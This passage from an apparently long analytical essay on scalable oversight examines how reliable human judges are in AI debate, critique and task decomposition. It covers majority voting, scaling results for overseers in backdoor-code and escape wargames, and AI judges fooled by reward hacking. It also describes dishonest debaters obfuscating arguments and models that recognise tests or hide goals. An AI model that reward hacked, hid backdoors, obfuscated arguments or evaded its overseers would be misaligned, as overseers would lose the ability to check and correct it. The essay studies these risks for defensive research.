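No study has yet measured how practice, unaided skill and the quality of a checker affect one another over time. Gan and Gan propose doing so with a stepped-wedge trial, the random-order rollout of a checking tool described earlier. Researchers would test everyone without the tool before the rollout and at intervals afterwards, and record how much people practised. They would also randomly assign some teams to extra training, to test whether it prevents unaided skill from declining.

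If unaided skill held steady despite less practice, the model would be overestimating how quickly skill fades in that kind of work. If modest training prevented the decline, organisations could use better checkers and still keep their reserve of unaided skill.

A stepped-wedge trial is poorly suited to slow effects because every team eventually gets the tool and no comparison group remains. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) found that these trials are much better at detecting short-term effects than long-term ones. Allowing for an effect that changes over time commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often much larger. Adding measurements before the rollout helps considerably, but adding them at the end helps little.

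*Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) explains that the usual analysis, which assumes that the effect appears at once and stays constant, can give an estimated effect with the wrong sign. This happens partly because the analysis compares teams that have just received the tool with teams that have had it for a while. If the longer-term users' skill is still falling, the new users look good by comparison, and a harmful tool can appear harmless or even beneficial.

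Developers keep updating AI tools, so a tool's effect on skill could depend on both how long a team has used it and which version is current. Lee and colleagues show that an analysis designed for effects that vary with one of these factors can be badly wrong when they vary with the other instead, and they do not cover effects that vary with both. Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the same version throughout and leaving some randomly chosen teams without the tool until the study ends. Kenny and colleagues note that a trial with such a comparison group usually has much more power to detect long-term effects.

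### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A test with planted errors measures only how well people find the kinds of errors that were planted. For AI-written research, Gan and Gan's examples of such errors include a sign error, an inappropriate statistical test, and test data that leaked into the training data.

Whether a reviewer catches an error can depend on the kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but an organisation that tested them only with inserted mistakes would not learn whether they notice missing information. Litvak doesn't know how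 closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

Breast screening offers some evidence that test scores can reflect performance at work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the annual test scores of 447 British mammogram readers with their screening records. Readers who detected many cancers in real patients scored significantly higher on the test than readers who detected few and recalled many healthy women for further tests.

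*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a smaller study of 41 readers, found that those who caught more cancers on a test also tended to improve more at detecting real cancers (a correlation of 0.69). But readers who were worse at dismissing healthy cases on the test also tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.53 between specificity and improvement). The test may therefore have partly identified readers who were more willing to suspect cancer, rather than those who were better at recognising it.

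An organisation that knows how planted and real errors differ can adjust its requirement. If reviewers miss real errors twice as often as planted ones, they must catch 95% of the planted errors to catch 90% of the real ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, this raises the required skill from 8.31 to about 10.6, before adding any reserve for skill lost during an outage.

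## How much human error scalable oversight schemes can absorb

Gan and Gan calculate how well people must perform alone when an automated checker fails. In scalable oversight, people always have AI help and judge only a small part of the problem, but one wrong judgement can still decide the result. How much error a scheme can absorb depends largely on how it combines people's judgements.

| Scheme | What the AI does | What a person must still judge | Effect of a wrong judgement |
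|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two systems argue until they disagree about one small claim | Whether that claim is true | The wrong side wins |
| Critique | Points to an alleged flaw | Whether the flaw is real and serious | A faulty output passes, or a good one fails |
| Task decomposition | Splits the problem and combines the answers | Each subtask, and whether the subtasks cover the whole problem | Depends on how many answers the conclusion needs |

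In critique, a person who assesses every alleged flaw perfectly will still accept a faulty output if the critic overlooks the fault.

### The question at the end of a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday, with one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether that answer defeats the objection, rather than compare every possible destination.

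Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they also proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge who makes no mistakes and can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. If the judge gets that check wrong, the liar can win.

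*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. This saves expensive human time but makes each judgement more important.

### Twenty judgements in a row, or five judges at once

Task decomposition can require many human judgements. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent sub-judgements all being right, and each is 98% reliable, it holds with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 95% reliability, which would seem competent as an evaluator's test score, the probability is only 36%.

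For the conclusion to hold 90% of the time, each judgement must be about 99.5% reliable. An organisation would need to see roughly 600 judgements without an error to be 95% confident of that reliability.

Asking several people each question can help. If five independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five judges vote independently on a two-option question and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single judge.

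Voting can make the chain of 20 judgements more reliable. If five independent judges, each 95% reliable, vote on every subtask, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time and the conclusion holds about 98% of the time. This takes 100 judgements instead of 20.

The benefit shrinks if judges make the same mistakes. If half of each judge's errors are on questions that mislead everyone, the majority will be wrong on at least 2.5% of subtasks, and the conclusion will hold only about 60% of the time. Adding judges can't fix this, because the same questions will mislead them too.

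The same thing happens with the judges who average 70%. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% on the rest. A vote of five judges is then right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and a vote of a thousand would reach only about 80%. On the misleading questions, a vote of five is right 16% of the time.

Shared errors affect a chain of judgements differently. If a judge's mistakes tend to occur together, more chains will contain no mistakes, but the chains that fail will contain several.

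Studies of AI judges show that their errors can overlap heavily. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Three judges that were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes would have reached 96%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 errors that a specialised grading model made with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of them. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, since so many systems disagreed with them, but the panel clearly did not provide an independent check.

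Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that adding an evaluator helps a panel tell cases apart only if the new evaluator can distinguish cases that all the others confuse. An organisation can't tell from its panel's results that the panel is inadequate, because a pass from evaluators who can't see the relevant difference looks like any other pass. Amoei and colleagues propose a test for errors shared by doctors and AI, which could also reveal whether a panel's members confuse the same cases.

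### What the debate proofs tolerate

A debate can fail even with a perfect judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims too hard for either side to check. The honest debater may know the argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw, so the judge never sees it. This "obfuscated arguments" problem arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

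In their solution, Alice divides her argument into claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then identify an estimate that is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by making her argument impossible to check. But Bob can defeat some correct arguments by assigning low probabilities to many of their claims. Alice can be sure of winning with a correct argument only if it is "stable", meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

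*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misrepresented paper could change the result. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

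The same rule favours arguments that can survive human error. Suppose a judge assesses all 99 papers and gets a random 5% of them wrong. If 66 support the claim, the judge will almost certainly still find a majority. If only 50 do, the judge will find a majority about 58% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

The proof still assumes that the judge's answers are correct, and small error rates can compound when checks are repeated. If Alice's argument has three levels, each giving Bob a one in four chance of picking a false claim, one debate has only a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. Bob needs about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing it. But if the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and one rejection is enough to defeat Alice, an honest Alice would survive all 190 debates only about 2% of the time. A dishonest Bob could defeat her even more often by choosing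 claims he expects the judge to get wrong.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that simply returns answers. Further progress therefore requires assumptions about how people judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have studied this far too little, even though AI training depends on human judgement at every stage.

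One such assumption is that people are wrong on no more than a small, known share of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a debate that tolerates these errors. One debater, Bob, can change the human's answers on up to that share of questions however he likes, and the other, Alice, wins only if her argument still holds after his changes. With ideal debaters, this works no matter which questions people get wrong.

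It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring human error. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win could learn to end most of their debates on that 1%. An evaluator's score on ordinary questions could therefore be a very poor guide to their reliability as a debate judge.

An organisation can test its judges on the final questions from debates between trained systems, but it would still need reference answers. When a commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate without them, the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers. Another option was to raise the assumed error rate until the method stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. That would find the highest error rate the method can allow for and still be useful, but it wouldn't show whether people's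 actual error rate is lower.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments about little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

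Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people), a statistically significant improvement. But guessing would have been right 50% of the time, which falls within the final score's 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have been no better than chance.

In another condition, a single AI system argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Final accuracy in the two conditions differed by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. So the experiment is better evidence that debate changed some wrong answers than that debate makes people reliable judges.

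Individual judges were right about 61% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was more useful here than among the programmers who reviewed an agent's code.

Even 65% accuracy is far too low for a scheme that needs several judgements to be right at once, because five independent judgements would all be right only about 12% of the time. The small claims at the end of a longer, recursive debate should be easier to judge than these whole debates, but the experiment did not test that.

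In earlier experiments, debate worked best when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), only the debaters could read the story under debate, and human judges did better than AI judges in every format tested. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently improve on the judge's own answers in that study unless the debaters had extra information. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges information they lack, which is less useful when they have the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

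Carro and colleagues tested debate with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven did not reliably improve results.

Having the AI judges discuss their answers could make them less accurate. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's view, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (26% against 18% in panels of three). Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that mixed models and simulated personalities, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. People might behave differently, but organisations should record each judge's answer before any discussion to tell whether the discussion helps.

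### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models play four games against one another and gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to predict results. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability:

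P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers compared these game ratings with a rating of each model's general ability, because general ability may help more in some games than in others.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success when the AI's general rating is 400 points higher |
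|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy during a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, so oversight adds almost no benefit. Debate looks much safer than the other games because random play almost never succeeds in them.

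These estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has a 90% chance of success, all three would succeed about 73% of the time.

The ratings also show that in debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

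The overseers were AI models, so the percentages can't be applied to people. The games were also simple, and Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a human. But an organisation that already tests a panel of people on each new model could plot the panel's success rate against the models' ability. If the rate fell steadily, the curve could show roughly the level of ability at which it would become unacceptable. A sudden drop at a higher level of ability would be harder to predict.

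### Subtasks on which experts disagree

All these calculations assume that each small question has an answer that people can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting up a problem won't always produce such questions. For example, to judge whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, researchers might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts may disagree about this however carefully they examine the experiment.

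If so, nobody can say whether a judge is 95% or 98% reliable on that subtask. A majority vote may only show which view is more popular. Even if everyone agrees, they may share a false assumption.

Combining the answers is difficult too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of producing a reassuring result in each study. If the studies were independent, it would pass all ten about 0.1% of the time. But if they all relied on an assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and its failure made every result reassuring, a dangerous model would pass all ten at least 5% of the time. A person could therefore assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

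This argument about what could go wrong includes no estimate of how many subtasks have this problem. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if the subtasks are easier to judge than the original question. Experts can express disagreement as probabilities instead of forcing a yes or no, and researchers can map which pieces of evidence share assumptions. These methods could reduce overconfidence, but people would still have to judge how strong the connections are.

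Besides sandwiching, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such schemes on research completed after a model's training cutoff. The researchers would know the outcome but the model would not, so they could check whether people working with the model reached the right conclusion.

### AI raters and machine-checked proofs

Perhaps people don't need to make most of these judgements. AI raters can assess far more work than people can, and on some tasks they are already more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, several AI judges were right about more than 90% of the statements after reading a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. In the safety tasks described earlier, AI help also made human raters correct the AI's mistakes less often, so keeping a person involved does not guarantee an independent check.

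AI raters can be fooled too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge provided the training rewards for models solving mathematics problems. A single model trained this way learned to earn higher rewards without a matching improvement in its answers. Training two models to debate each other reduced the problem. But the researchers expect debaters to learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them, and they warn that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements.

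The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers. Without them, people have to check the AI raters on a sample of cases, and they may make the same mistakes as the raters. AI raters could therefore greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed, but competent judges would still have to make the rest.

**Machine-checked proofs are a stronger alternative.** When software checks a proof written in Lean, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major results, so people could rely on them without following every step. Software makes all 20 judgements in the chain, so the chain is no longer a problem.

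People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof checker can't detect the omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid.

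An error in the theory of debate shows how much depends on definitions. The main theorem in an early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had an error because of how the paper defined stability. Three of them later found and corrected it. A proof checker would have rejected an invalid proof, but people would still have had to find a definition that made the theorem true and decide whether that definition captured the kind of argument they cared about.

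Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, and an organisation can test whether people do it well. It could give evaluators requirements in ordinary language alongside formal versions, leave a condition out of some of the formal versions, and measure how often evaluators catch the omissions and how often they raise false alarms. Evaluators would need to understand both the formal language and the purpose of the requirement. A person who could no longer follow the proof might still check the statement reliably.

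But few safety questions can be stated formally, so decisions such as whether to release a model still depend on the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Conditions that nobody routinely tracks

Oversight can also become harder because AI systems change, even if people's judgement stays the same. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research on this risk for *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists several properties of models that current oversight methods rely on, such as writing out much of their reasoning in text and having only a limited ability to recognise and manipulate tests.

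The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate. Some of these changes have already begun. Leading models, for example, are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Other changes may never happen, and the experts disagreed about whether developers will adopt models that reason entirely in internal states that people can't read.

Developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. If models wrote down less of their reasoning, human judges might become less accurate because they had less evidence to examine. An organisation that tested only its judges could mistake this for a loss of skill.

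Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, and design systems to preserve them. Those measurements would show whether the evidence people rely on is still available, but developers would need separate tests to find out whether people can still interpret it.
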